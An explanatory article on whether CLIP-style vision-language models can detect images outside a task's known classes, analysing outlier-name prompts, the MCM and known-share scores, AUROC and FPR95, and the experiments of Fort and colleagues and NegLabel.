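# Do vision-language models know what lies outside the known classes? Outlier-class prompts and how to test them

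## How does a vision-language model tell known classes from unseen ones?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system trained on pictures and text together. One family of these models turns each image or phrase into a list of numbers that a program can compare with others. A user can then sort photographs into categories by typing the category names, without providing any example photographs. The best-known model in this family is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021.

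CLIP classifies an image by choosing from a list of names the user has typed, so it returns one of those names even when the image fits none of them. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tree labelled as a bird. The field of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to flag such images. With CLIP, this often works much better when the user also types the names of things outside the known classes that might turn up. What we can conclude about the model from this improvement depends on how the scores work, which in turn depends on how CLIP learned.

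### Learning from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each produces an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, which is rescaled to length 1 so that every image and every text becomes a point on the same high-dimensional sphere. The cosine similarity of two embeddings measures how closely their directions agree. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

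The training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns by comparing right pairings with wrong ones. Radford and colleagues fed in batches of 32,768 pairs, computed the cosine between every image and every text in the batch, and adjusted both encoders to raise the cosines of the real pairs and lower the rest. For image *i*, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/T)}$$

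where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between image *i* and text *j*, and *N* is the batch size. A matching term does the same for each text across all the images. The fraction is a softmax: it exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1.

The temperature *T* controls how strongly the softmax favours the text with the highest cosine similarity to the image. CLIP learns *T* during training, but Radford and colleagues capped 1/*T* at 100, so *T* cannot fall below 0.01. At that setting, a text whose cosine is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one whose cosine is 0.05 higher gets about 148 times the weight. The softmax has to turn small differences in cosine into large differences in share because the cosines are close together. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu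 and colleagues, 2024) puts them at around 0.3 for a matching image and text and around 0.1 for a mismatched pair.

In this kind of training, the batch always contains the right text for each image, and the loss falls as that text's score rises relative to the others. The model is never shown an image without its matching text and rewarded for giving every text a low score.

*The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how SigLIP, a later encoder, replaces CLIP's softmax over the batch with a separate yes-or-no (sigmoid) loss for each image-text pair. CLIP-style encoders remain the most common way for current vision-language models to take in images, according to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), and many newer models use the SigLIP variant. Research on outliers has mostly used CLIP itself. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution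 Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) reviewed papers from the leading conferences and journals and found only a few that used other models.

### From captions to class names

To classify an image, the user puts each class name into a short text, called a class-name prompt, and the text encoder embeds it. The program computes the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each prompt embedding, applies a softmax, and returns the class name with the highest probability. This is called zero-shot classification because it involves no training on images from the task.

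The wording around a class name affects accuracy. A bare name can be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues give the example of "crane", which is both a machine and a bird in ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. CLIP's training texts are also usually full sentences and rarely single words. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

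### What "unseen" means here

A known class is one on the task's list, and any other class is an outlier class. The literature calls these in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD). Ming and colleagues explicitly base this distinction on the task, not the pretraining data. Miyai and colleagues adopt the same definition in their survey, under which an outlier is an image that matches none of the class texts the user has provided.

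An outlier class here is one that the task doesn't list, even if the model's training data included it. In older usage, the class was also missing from the training data, as zebras are for a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's training data with 500,000 search queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and every entry in WordNet, a large lexical database of English. That data almost certainly contains captioned images of zebras, but zebra is still an outlier class for a task that lists only "horse" and "deer".

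Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, observe that "unknown" usually means only that the method has no images of the outlier classes. In some methods described this way, the system already contains the text for those classes.

### A score from the known names alone

A detector needs a number for each image and a threshold. Images that score above the threshold count as known, and the rest count as outliers. The simplest number takes the softmax over the known names and keeps the largest share. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, introduced this idea for ordinary classifiers. Ming and colleagues carried it over to CLIP as Maximum Concept Matching, or MCM:

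$$\text{MCM}(x) = \max_{i}\ \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/T)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the cosine between image *x* and the prompt for known class *i*, and *K* is the number of known classes. The reasoning is that an image of a known class should match one name clearly better than the others, while an outlier should match all of them about equally badly.

In the task with two known classes, "horse" and "deer", a photograph of a zebra might have cosine 0.28 with "horse" and 0.27 with "deer" (invented figures of a realistic size). At *T* = 0.01 the two terms are exp(28) and exp(27), and MCM is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73, so the model fairly confidently classifies the zebra as a horse.

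Cosines of 0.18 and 0.17 would also give 0.73, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. It therefore drops the information about how well the image matches the list as a whole. Ming and colleagues found that detection on large tasks works better without this information. They compared MCM with the plain maximum cosine, using ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known list. At thresholds that accepted 95% of the known images, the plain cosine also accepted 69% of outliers on average, while MCM accepted 43%. Their explanation is that the best cosine for a known image and the best cosine for an outlier often overlap, while the gap between the best cosine and the average tends to be larger for known images. On an easy task, with a list of car models as the known classes, the two scores did equally well.

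That comparison used the same encoders, images and typed names throughout. Changing only the formula moved the error rate by 26 percentage points, so a better detection score alone is not evidence that a model contains more knowledge about outliers.

The MCM score also depends on the temperature, *T*. Ming and colleagues used *T* = 1 by default, not the 0.01 in the example. At *T* = 1, the zebra's MCM is 0.5025, barely above an even split between two names. Small differences are enough, because only the order of the images' scores matters when applying a threshold. In one of their tests with 100 known classes, the cut-off between known and outlier images was about 0.011, just above the 0.010 that an even split would give.

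### Measuring a detector

Papers on this problem often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images, so it needs no threshold.

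*In or Out?* (2023) defines FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, as the share of outliers that pass when the tester sets the threshold so that 95% of known images pass. A lower FPR95 is better.

AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. On the 1,000-class ImageNet task, MCM with a mid-sized CLIP model reached a high average AUROC of 90.8%, but its FPR95 was the 43% already mentioned, so more than four in ten outliers still passed as known. FPR95 figures from different papers may also not be comparable, because papers can define the measure differently. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, treats outliers as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of known images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers.

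Results also depend heavily on which outliers the tester picks. Outliers that closely resemble the known classes, called near outliers, are harder to detect than far outliers, which have little in common with them. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) gives an example using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday classes. Several earlier methods had separated these from far outliers, house numbers in street photographs, with an AUROC close to 99%. For near outliers from CIFAR-10, a related dataset with ten classes such as cat, truck and ship, the best earlier result was about 85%. Fort and colleagues also tried a slightly easier version of this near-outlier task by eye and estimated their own AUROC at 96%, so some of the difficulty lies in the images.

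The division between near and far outliers is less clear for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues judged its 1,000 classes too varied for a split by meaning, so they called an outlier dataset "near" if the existing detectors they tested did badly on it. They class iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, as far, while Li and colleagues, who go by similarity of meaning, class it as near. A result on "near outliers" of ImageNet is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which dataset was used.

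### Adding names from outside the list

MCM uses the known names only, but nothing in CLIP's design limits the list to them. A user can add outlier prompts, texts that stand for something outside the known classes, and let them compete for the image. Fort and colleagues were the first to do this with CLIP, and Jiang and colleagues later did it with thousands of words from a dictionary database. Both use what can be called the known share, the fraction of the total exponentiated similarity that falls on the known names:

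$$\text{known share}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{known}}\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{known}}\exp(s_i/T)\;+\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{outlier prompts}}\exp(s_j/T)}$$

A low value marks an outlier. Without outlier prompts, the known share is 1 for every image, so the score cannot identify outliers. Jiang and colleagues set *T* to 0.01 by default, a hundredth of the MCM default, so differences between the two methods' published results could reflect the change in *T* as well as the added words.

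The numerator sums over the known names, whereas MCM takes a maximum. Jiang and colleagues chose the sum because CLIP easily confuses similar classes, such as huskies and malamutes. When both breeds are on the known list, a sum keeps that confusion from counting against the image. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, describe a version that puts only the best-matching known name in the numerator. They report that comparing an image's similarity to the known names with its similarity to an outlier prompt separates known from unseen classes better than using similarity to the known names alone. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) both still start from the same general arrangement and propose better ways to choose the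 added texts.

Back to the zebra. The user now adds the outlier prompt "zebra", and its cosine with the photograph is 0.31. The new term, exp(31), is about 20 times exp(28), and the known share comes to 0.06. A photograph of a horse in fog, also with invented cosines, makes a useful comparison:

| Photograph | "horse" | "deer" | "zebra" | MCM (known names only) | Known share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
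| Zebra | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Horse in fog | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

MCM gives these two images the same score because "horse" leads "deer" by 0.01 in both. With the third word on the list, the image that is hard to place among the known classes and the one that belongs outside them score at opposite ends of the scale.

The encoders produced the 0.31, and they had produced the zebra's embedding before anyone typed "zebra". CLIP showed recognition here, which means matching an outlier image to its class name once the name is available. Coverage means supplying the names that matter without being told which classes the test contains, and in this example a person did that. The calculation didn't require rejection, which would mean representing "neither a horse nor a deer" without naming the animal.

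## What did the first experiment with outlier names show?

In the first experiment with outlier prompts for CLIP, as in the zebra example, people supplied the outlier names. Fort and colleagues took the names of the outlier classes from the test dataset's labels and added them to CLIP's options, which raised AUROC by as much as 25 percentage points. We call a vocabulary made from the true names of the test's outlier classes an oracle vocabulary.

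### Ten extra words

Most of the paper is about image-only networks that Fort and colleagues trained further on the known classes. They tried to improve these networks with outlier exposure, which means also training the detector on example images of outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, one example image from each of the ten outlier classes raised AUROC from 96% to 98.7%. With CLIP, they could try a weaker version that gave the detector the names of the outlier classes instead of example images.

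The experiment used OpenAI's CLIP model ViT-B/32 without further training. For the two CIFAR datasets, the program compared each image with 110 names, 100 from one dataset and ten from the other. The score was the known share. For SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the only outlier prompt was the word "number".

| Known classes | Outlier images | Outlier prompts | AUROC, known names only | AUROC, with outlier prompts |
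|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | the 10 CIFAR-10 names | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | the 100 CIFAR-100 names | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | "number" | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | "number" | 96.90% | 99.95% |

With only the known names on the list (first row), a random outlier scored higher than a random known image about 31% of the time. Adding ten words to the list reduced this to about 5%.

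Fort and colleagues also gave example images of the outlier classes to an image-only network without the extra training on CIFAR-100. It reached 93.25% with three images per class and 95.73% with ten. CLIP therefore did about as well with ten typed words as that network did with 30 to 100 labelled photographs, and the network's final layer had also learned from CIFAR-100's training images.

The SVHN rows test something different. SVHN's classes are the ten digits, but "number" describes the whole dataset rather than any one class. A high score there means that CLIP can tell pictures of house numbers from pictures of everything else, not that it can tell a 3 from an 8.

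### How much of the gain depends on the starting point?

The known share can't rank images without outlier prompts, so the 69.49% must come from another score, presumably the largest softmax share, which is the paper's baseline elsewhere. The choice of score affects the measured gain from adding names, because the figure without names varies a good deal from one score to another.

*CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023) reports results for the same pair of datasets and the same size of CLIP model, using weights from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. With only the known names, the largest softmax share gave an AUROC of 77.83%, and the largest raw similarity gave 85.20%. On ImageNet, Ming and colleagues had found that the softmax share did better. Measured from 85.20%, the improvement to 94.68% would be about 9 points instead of 25. This comparison is rough because the two experiments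 used different weights, but I would not attribute the full 25 points to the ten names.

 

The baseline is also lower when CIFAR-100 is the known list (69.49%) than when CIFAR-10 is (89.17%), probably because of which classes each list contains. Every CIFAR-10 class is an animal or a vehicle, and CIFAR-100 has many of both. When CIFAR-100 is the known list, an outlier such as an automobile is therefore similar to known classes such as "bus" and "pickup truck". When CIFAR-10 is the known list, many of the outliers are flowers, fruit or household devices, which don't resemble any of the ten known classes.

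### Why 94.68% appears twice

With the outlier names added, both directions give exactly 94.68%. A short calculation shows that the two figures must be equal because they are the same measurement.

Let *s* be the share of an image's total that falls on the CIFAR-100 names. The shares of all 110 names sum to 1, so the share on the CIFAR-10 names is 1 − *s*. Now draw a random image *a* from CIFAR-100 and a random image *b* from CIFAR-10. If CIFAR-100 is the known list, AUROC is the probability that *s*(*a*) is greater than *s*(*b*). If CIFAR-10 is the known list, the score becomes 1 − *s*, the image that ought to score higher is *b*, and AUROC is

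$$\Pr\big[\,1-s(b) > 1-s(a)\,\big] = \Pr\big[\,s(a) > s(b)\,\big]$$

which is the same probability. Suppose a sunflower from CIFAR-100 has *s* = 0.9 and a truck from CIFAR-10 has *s* = 0.1. After the swap the sunflower scores 0.1 and the truck 0.9, and the detector still has the pair in the right order. Ties stay ties.

The argument holds for any encoder, any temperature and any two lists of names, even nonsense names, as long as the images and the prompts stay the same. The second 94.68% therefore adds no evidence to the first, and the gains of 25 points in one direction and 5.5 points in the other differ only because the baselines differ. FPR95 doesn't have this symmetry, because the tester sets its threshold using only the known images.

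### A choice between two named lists

Because swapping the two lists doesn't change the result, nothing in the calculation marks either one as unknown. CLIP sorts images between two sets of named classes, and the tester decides afterwards which set to call "outliers".

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that using any finite list of names makes a closed-set assumption, which is that every image belongs to one of the options. Expanding the list from 100 names to 110 does not remove this assumption.

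Suppose an image belongs to neither list and matches all 110 names equally badly. Its known share is 100/110, or 0.91, if CIFAR-100 is the known list, but 10/110, or 0.09, if CIFAR-10 is. The score then depends only on the lengths of the two lists. The experiment contained no such images, so this problem could not lower its AUROC.

Miller and colleagues tested CLIP on 50,000 images, with and without the correct name available. Given all 1,000 ImageNet names, CLIP chose the right one for 62.1% of the images. The researchers then showed it each image again with the correct name removed from the list, so that any answer was wrong. They looked for a threshold on the largest softmax share that would keep 95% of the earlier right answers and screen out the wrong ones. At that threshold, only 46.2% of the answers that passed were right. The test is severe because similar names stay on the list,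 such as "malamute" when "husky" is removed. Still, the model and images were the same in both runs, so whether CLIP gave a useful answer or a confident mistake depended on whether the right name was available.

### Recognition, coverage and rejection

People who say a model "knows" about classes outside its list may mean any of three abilities, and the CIFAR experiment bears on each differently.

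The experiment suggests that CLIP is capable of recognition, meaning that it can match an outlier image to a supplied name. CLIP usually placed photographs of frogs and ships nearer to the ten added names than to the hundred others.

The known share only measures which list of names an image matches better. If CLIP mistakes an automobile for a truck, the score still counts the image as an outlier, since both names are on the CIFAR-10 list. To find out whether CLIP recognises each class, a tester would need to check which name scored highest. AUROC can also count a correct match as a mistake. Fort and colleagues found a fox among the CIFAR-10 images labelled "cat", and "fox" is a CIFAR-100 class, so matching that image to "fox" would lower the score. They also found many vans in CIFAR-10's "automobile" class, while CIFAR-100 puts vans under "bus". Some of the missing 5% may therefore be due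 to faults in the labels.

The experiment assumes coverage, because the researchers copied the outlier names from the labels. Coverage doesn't require exact names. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a system flags a photograph of a boat although "boat" is not among its outlier prompts, because other outlier prompts match the picture better than the known names do. But a person or a system still has to come up with related names.

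Sometimes nobody can name the outliers in advance. Fort and colleagues also worked on a benchmark of bacterial DNA, where the known classes are those biologists discovered before 2011 and the test outliers are those they discovered after 2016. Someone setting up a detector in 2011 could not have named those outliers. A benchmark has an oracle vocabulary because its makers have already labelled everything in it.

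The experiment doesn't test whether the model can reject an image without a name for what it shows. All 110 options name something, and an image counts as an outlier only if it matches one of the ten outlier names. Fort and colleagues made one attempt at such rejection, adding "the opposite of" to each known name, but it did worse than using the known names alone.

### The human comparison

Next to the human estimate of 96% on the CIFAR pair, CLIP's 94.68% looks almost human. The details make the comparison much weaker.

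One author did the task in three sessions in April 2021, looking at 3,780 images in groups of 20 and clicking on those that belonged to CIFAR-10. The sessions gave 96.14%, 95.67% and 96.03%, for a weighted average of 95.90%. Fort and colleagues say they don't claim this is the best a person could do.

Also, the person could only click an image or leave it alone, so their AUROC is the average of the share of CIFAR-10 images they clicked and the share of CIFAR-100 images they left alone. CLIP gives each image a graded score, so ranking a doubtful image below a clear one can raise its AUROC. The person's AUROC would probably have been higher if they had been able to rate their confidence.

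The most important difference for the question of knowledge is that the person worked from the ten CIFAR-10 names and had no list of outlier names. CLIP's result under that condition is the 89.17% in the table. The comparison is still inexact, because the person was an author of the paper and presumably had a fair idea of what CIFAR-100 contains. But the person could look at a lamp and see that it was none of the ten things. That is rejection, or perhaps coverage done mentally, and CLIP did not have to do either to get its 94.68%.

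### What the paper claimed

Fort and colleagues called their method "a very weak form of outlier exposure". They suggested it for applications where a team has no outlier images but may know the names or descriptions of the outlier classes. They did not claim that CLIP could find those names or that it would flag an image that fits neither list.

They did report that the method beat the previous best result on the CIFAR pair, which was about 85%. The earlier method had trained on CIFAR-100's labelled images, whereas CLIP had not but was given the outlier names. They attributed the result to the strength of CLIP's pretraining. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it because they didn't compare CLIP with a weaker model of the same kind.

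Miyai and colleagues credit the experiment with introducing zero-shot outlier detection, but Esmaeilpour and colleagues say their own system was first because the earlier method needs the outlier names. They call this requirement "not practical in real world scenarios" and left the method out of their comparisons for that reason. Ming and colleagues make a similar complaint and present MCM as a method that needs no information about the outliers.

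Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "zero-shot". Miyai and colleagues use it for methods that use no images of the known classes, even if the user typed in every outlier name. A reader who sees "zero-shot" in a results table therefore still has to find out where the names came from. Newer methods mostly work on the assumption that the true names are unavailable and take substitutes from large text collections, as *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* describes.

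### Four other explanations for the gain

At least four things could produce some or all of the jump from 69% to 95% even if CLIP does not know what lies outside the CIFAR-100 classes. They can also operate together.

The gain may come from the testers giving the model the names of the outlier classes, an objection raised by Esmaeilpour and colleagues. Detecting the unknown is hard mainly because no one knows what will turn up, and the oracle vocabulary removes that difficulty. If this explains the gain, the gain should shrink when the names come from someone who hasn't seen the test labels.

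**The extra prompts only rescale the score.** Let *K* be the sum of exp(*s*/*T*) over the known names, and suppose that the outlier prompts are so uninformative that their own sum is the same number *C* for every image. The known share is then

$$\frac{K}{K+C}$$

which rises whenever *K* rises. The detector would rank images by their total similarity to the known list, and the outlier words would contribute nothing except a constant. That ranking can still beat the largest softmax share, which ignores how well an image matches the list as a whole.

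Some evidence suggests that this matters for the CIFAR pair. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* includes the energy score, which ranks images by a total like *K*. With no outlier names, it reached 84.04%, about 6 points more than the largest softmax share with the same weights. A change of formula could therefore account for part of the 25 points. If rescaling accounted for all of them, meaningless words would work as well as real names. Miller and colleagues did find that random strings such as "braxl" catch some outliers.

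**The datasets differ in style.** A detector might separate two datasets by their typical framing, sharpness or background rather than by the objects in them. This is a serious worry for SVHN, where all the images are close-ups of house numbers and one word describes them all. It is less of a worry for the two CIFAR datasets, which have the same makers and image size (32 by 32 pixels).

Splitting a single dataset into known and outlier classes removes most of the difference in style. Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested such splits, using outlier names that a caption generator proposed for each image. With six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as outliers, adding the names raised AUROC from 88.0% to 93.0%. With 20 CIFAR-100 classes as known and 80 as outliers, it rose from 78.1% to 82.1%. These gains are smaller than the 25-point gain, but the names come from a different source and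 the baselines are higher. The results show that outlier names can help even when the known and outlier images come from the same dataset.

**The outlier classes were common in pretraining.** Airplanes, cats and trucks are among the most photographed things on the internet, so CLIP's training data must have included many captioned images of them. Miller and colleagues go further and say that datasets on this scale contain most conceivable object classes. On this explanation, CLIP does recognise the outliers, but its success with ten everyday classes is little evidence that it would recognise a rare beetle or a machine that went on sale last month. If familiarity drives the gain, the gain should shrink as the outlier classes become rarer in the pretraining data.

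### Is using a supplied name a real ability?

The testers gave CLIP the same ten words for every image, so the list did not indicate which photographs showed a frog. That information had to come from CLIP's encoders, which had not been trained specifically on these images or classes. This is a good reply to the objection that the testers supplied the answer.

The model needed to know the outlier concepts to get this result, because an improvement well beyond the rescaling effect requires it to connect each name with the right pictures. An ordinary classifier trained on the CIFAR-100 classes cannot take the word "automobile" as input and needs example images instead. If a model accepts text but has never learned what "automobile" refers to, the word's embedding points in an arbitrary direction. Adding the word would then lower the known share about as much for a picture of a sunflower as for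 one of a car, and the ranking would hardly change except through the rescaling effect.

I find this reply convincing as far as recognition goes, and it leaves the objection about coverage untouched.

 

CLIP's recognition accuracy also varies with the kind of image. *COOkeD* (2025), a study of combining several detectors, reports that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy drops sharply on textures and satellite photographs. On such unfamiliar images it detected near outliers very poorly, and a small image-only network trained on textures did much better. CLIP was given only the known names in that comparison, so it isn't a direct test of outlier prompts. But if CLIP can't reliably match the names of the known textures to their pictures, adding the names of other textures is unlikely to help much.

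## How much of the gain survives when the outlier words are random or meaningless?

Fort and colleagues copied their outlier prompts from the test's own labels. If these names help because CLIP matches them to images of what they name, words chosen without knowledge of the test should help less, and meaningless strings should barely help. Much of the evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, whose method, NegLabel, takes its outlier prompts from a dictionary. They also tried it with several other word lists.

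### Ten thousand dictionary words

NegLabel starts from the tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives in WordNet. It embeds each word and each known class name with CLIP's text encoder, then ranks the words by their distance from the known names, without using any images.

Each word has a thousand distances, one to each ImageNet class. Jiang and colleagues sort these from nearest to farthest and take the value 5% of the way along, so a word's rank depends on its distance from roughly its 50th-nearest class name. Using only the nearest name would let one odd class name determine a word's rank. The choice makes little difference to AUROC, which is 94.21% with the 5% point, 94.15% with the median and 93.97% with the nearest name.

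The program keeps the 10,000 most distant words, a step known as mining. It then divides them into 100 groups of 100, calculates the known share for each group and averages the results. Grouping limits the harm when a photograph of a known class happens to lie very close to one dictionary word. In a single list of 10,000, that word could pull the known share almost to zero, but with 100 groups it can lower the average by at most 0.01. On ImageNet, grouping reduced FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%. When Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) re-ran NegLabel with a larger CLIP model in *ClusterMine*, they saw no benefit from grouping and left it out.

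Words rank higher only because they have little to do with the known classes. Nobody tries to guess what the outliers will be.

### Why unrelated words can help

To explain why this works, Jiang and colleagues analyse a simplified detector that ignores the known names and counts matches. A word matches an image if their cosine exceeds a fixed cut-off. Suppose that a known image matches any given word with probability $p_1$, that an outlier does so with probability $p_2$, and that there are *M* words. If the matches are independent, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, with an average of $Mp_1$ for known images and $Mp_2$ for outliers. The detector flags images that have many matches. Replacing the binomial with a normal distribution, which is accurate for large *M*, gives

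$$\text{FPR95} = \Phi\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}-\sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and 1.645 is the value that it exceeds 5% of the time.

Suppose a known image matches each word with probability $p_1$ = 0.02 and an outlier with probability $p_2$ = 0.03 (invented figures). With 1,000 words, a known image matches 20 on average and an outlier matches 30. The threshold that accepts 95% of known images is about 27 matches, and about 31% of outliers fall below it and are mistaken for known images. With 4,000 words, the averages are 80 and 120, the threshold is about 95, and only about 1% of outliers are mistaken for known images. More words help because the gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of words, *M*, while the spread around each average grows only with the square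 root of *M*.

The argument requires only that $p_2$ be larger than $p_1$, so no word has to name the outlier. "Misty" qualifies if it matches a photograph of a valley a little more often than it matches photographs of the known classes. A meaningless string would also qualify if its embedding happened to lie slightly nearer to outliers than to known images. Mining for words far from the known names helps by lowering $p_1$. CLIP's training places images near their own texts, so these words should usually be far from the known images too.

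Jiang and colleagues also ran the match-counting detector on real images, with a cosine cut-off of 0.25, and it reached an AUROC of 78.12% and an FPR95 of 60.97%. Outliers therefore match the mined words more often than known images do on average, although the AUROC ranged from 62% on Places, a set of scene photographs, to 99% on iNaturalist. The known share, calculated on the same words without grouping, reached an AUROC of 93.76%. Much of NegLabel's accuracy therefore comes from weighing the mined words against the known names, a step the binomial argument leaves out.

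### Why the matches are not independent

An image's matches to different words are correlated. An image that matches "shrub" will probably also match "bush" and "hedge", and a cluttered street scene may match more words of every kind than a plain photograph of a cup.

Even a weak correlation has a large effect. If the matches of any two words have correlation ρ, the variance of the count is

$$M\,p(1-p)\,\big[1+(M-1)\rho\big]$$

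and the *M* words separate the images only as well as $M/[1+(M-1)\rho]$ independent words would. That number can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.01, the 4,000 words in the example do the work of about 98 independent ones, and more than three-quarters of outliers pass as known instead of 1%.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption fails as the list grows, because new words repeat the meaning of old ones or distinguish less well between known images and outliers. In an appendix, they give each word its own matching probability, but they still assume the matches are independent when they add up the variances.

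In their measurements, adding more words soon stopped helping much. Going from 1,000 to 50,000 words drawn at random from WordNet reduced FPR95 only from 35.69% to 34.03%. With mined words, FPR95 reached its minimum at 10,000 words and had risen to 31.67% by 50,000. The mined words added late are the closest to the known names, and they match known images too often.

### Random words, distant words and Wikipedia titles

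The figures below are for a mid-sized CLIP model with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known classes. They are averages over four outlier datasets: iNaturalist, two collections of scenes and one of textures.

| Outlier prompts | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 90.82% | 43.93% |
| 100 random WordNet words | 90.27% | 45.00% |
| 1,000 random WordNet words | 91.67% | 35.69% |
| 10,000 random WordNet words | 92.01% | 34.69% |
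| 10,000 mined WordNet words | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| The 100 most distant WordNet words | 53.16% | 99.24% |
| 10,000 mined English Wikipedia titles | 88.16% | 47.78% |
| True names of the outlier classes | 96.88% | 14.69% |

Using 10,000 randomly drawn nouns and adjectives as outlier words reduced FPR95 by about nine points compared with MCM. Jiang and colleagues repeated the draw ten times, and the standard deviation was only 0.25 points, so the gain did not depend on a lucky list. But the words still had meanings. A random sample of that size is bound to include some plants, landscapes and surfaces, so CLIP may have recognised some of the outliers from words close to their names. The comparison therefore shows the gain without word selection, but testing whether meaning matters requires strings that refer to nothing.

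With the 100 most distant words, AUROC was between 53.0% and 53.4% on all four outlier datasets, hardly better than chance. Jiang and colleagues explain that words this remote from the known classes are also remote from the outliers, so $p_2$ is barely larger than $p_1$. That may be right, but it looks odd that the four scores were so similar and that AUROC on iNaturalist jumped to 99.2% when the list grew to 200 words. Rounding is another possible cause. If the words are so distant that the computer rounds the known share of nearly every image to exactly 1, most pairs of images tie and AUROC falls towards 50% whatever the words mean.

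The Wikipedia result is the clearest evidence that real words can make detection worse. Jiang and colleagues took 70,000 random article titles and mined 10,000 of them in the usual way, and the detector did worse than MCM, which uses no outlier prompts. Titles from the French Wikipedia gave a similar AUROC (88.46%) and an even higher FPR95 (54.65%). Most of the loss with the English titles came from the texture photographs, where AUROC fell to 73.38%, compared with 86.12% for MCM. Many Wikipedia titles are names of people, places and works, which probably explains why they match photographs of surfaces so poorly. A list of English words tagged by part of speech did much better, with an AUROC of 92.84%.

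The temperature matters as much as the choice of words. With the true outlier names and *T* = 1, AUROC was 84.91% and FPR95 was 64.20%, which is worse than MCM without any outlier names. With the same names and CLIP embeddings, changing *T* to 0.01 raised AUROC to 96.88% and lowered FPR95 to 14.69%, the values in the table.

### What would completely uninformative words do?

If the outlier words are uninformative and their prompts contribute the same total for every image, the known share ranks images only by *K*, the sum of exp(*s*/*T*) over the known names. The energy score, $T\log K$, also increases with *K*, so the two scores rank the images identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95. This holds however many outlier words there are and however large their total is. It also holds with grouping, because an average of increasing functions of *K* also increases with *K*.

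The energy score can still look like knowledge of outliers. In the example with "horse" and "deer" as the known classes, replace the prompt "zebra" with 10,000 words that all have cosine 0.20 with every photograph. At *T* = 0.01 the results are:

| Photograph | "horse" | "deer" | Known share with 10,000 identical words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear horse | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Zebra | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
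| Horse in fog | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The zebra now looks like an outlier, although no word on the list is related to zebras. It scores low because it fits "horse" less well than a clear photograph of a horse does. The horse in fog fits even less well, so it wrongly scores lower than the zebra. With the single prompt "zebra", the foggy horse correctly scored higher, with a known share of 0.96 compared with 0.06 for the zebra.

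Jiang and colleagues' energy-score baseline, which uses no outlier prompts, may indicate how well uninformative words would do on ImageNet. It reaches 79.57% AUROC and 82.21% FPR95, far worse than the result for 10,000 random words. This gap would rule out rescaling as the explanation if the two scores used the same temperature, but the paper does not give the baseline's temperature. At *T* = 1, the energy score ranks images roughly by their average cosine with all 1,000 class names, which is a poor indicator of whether any one name fits. At *T* = 0.01, the best-matching names largely determine the score, which lies between the highest cosine and that cosine plus 0.07.

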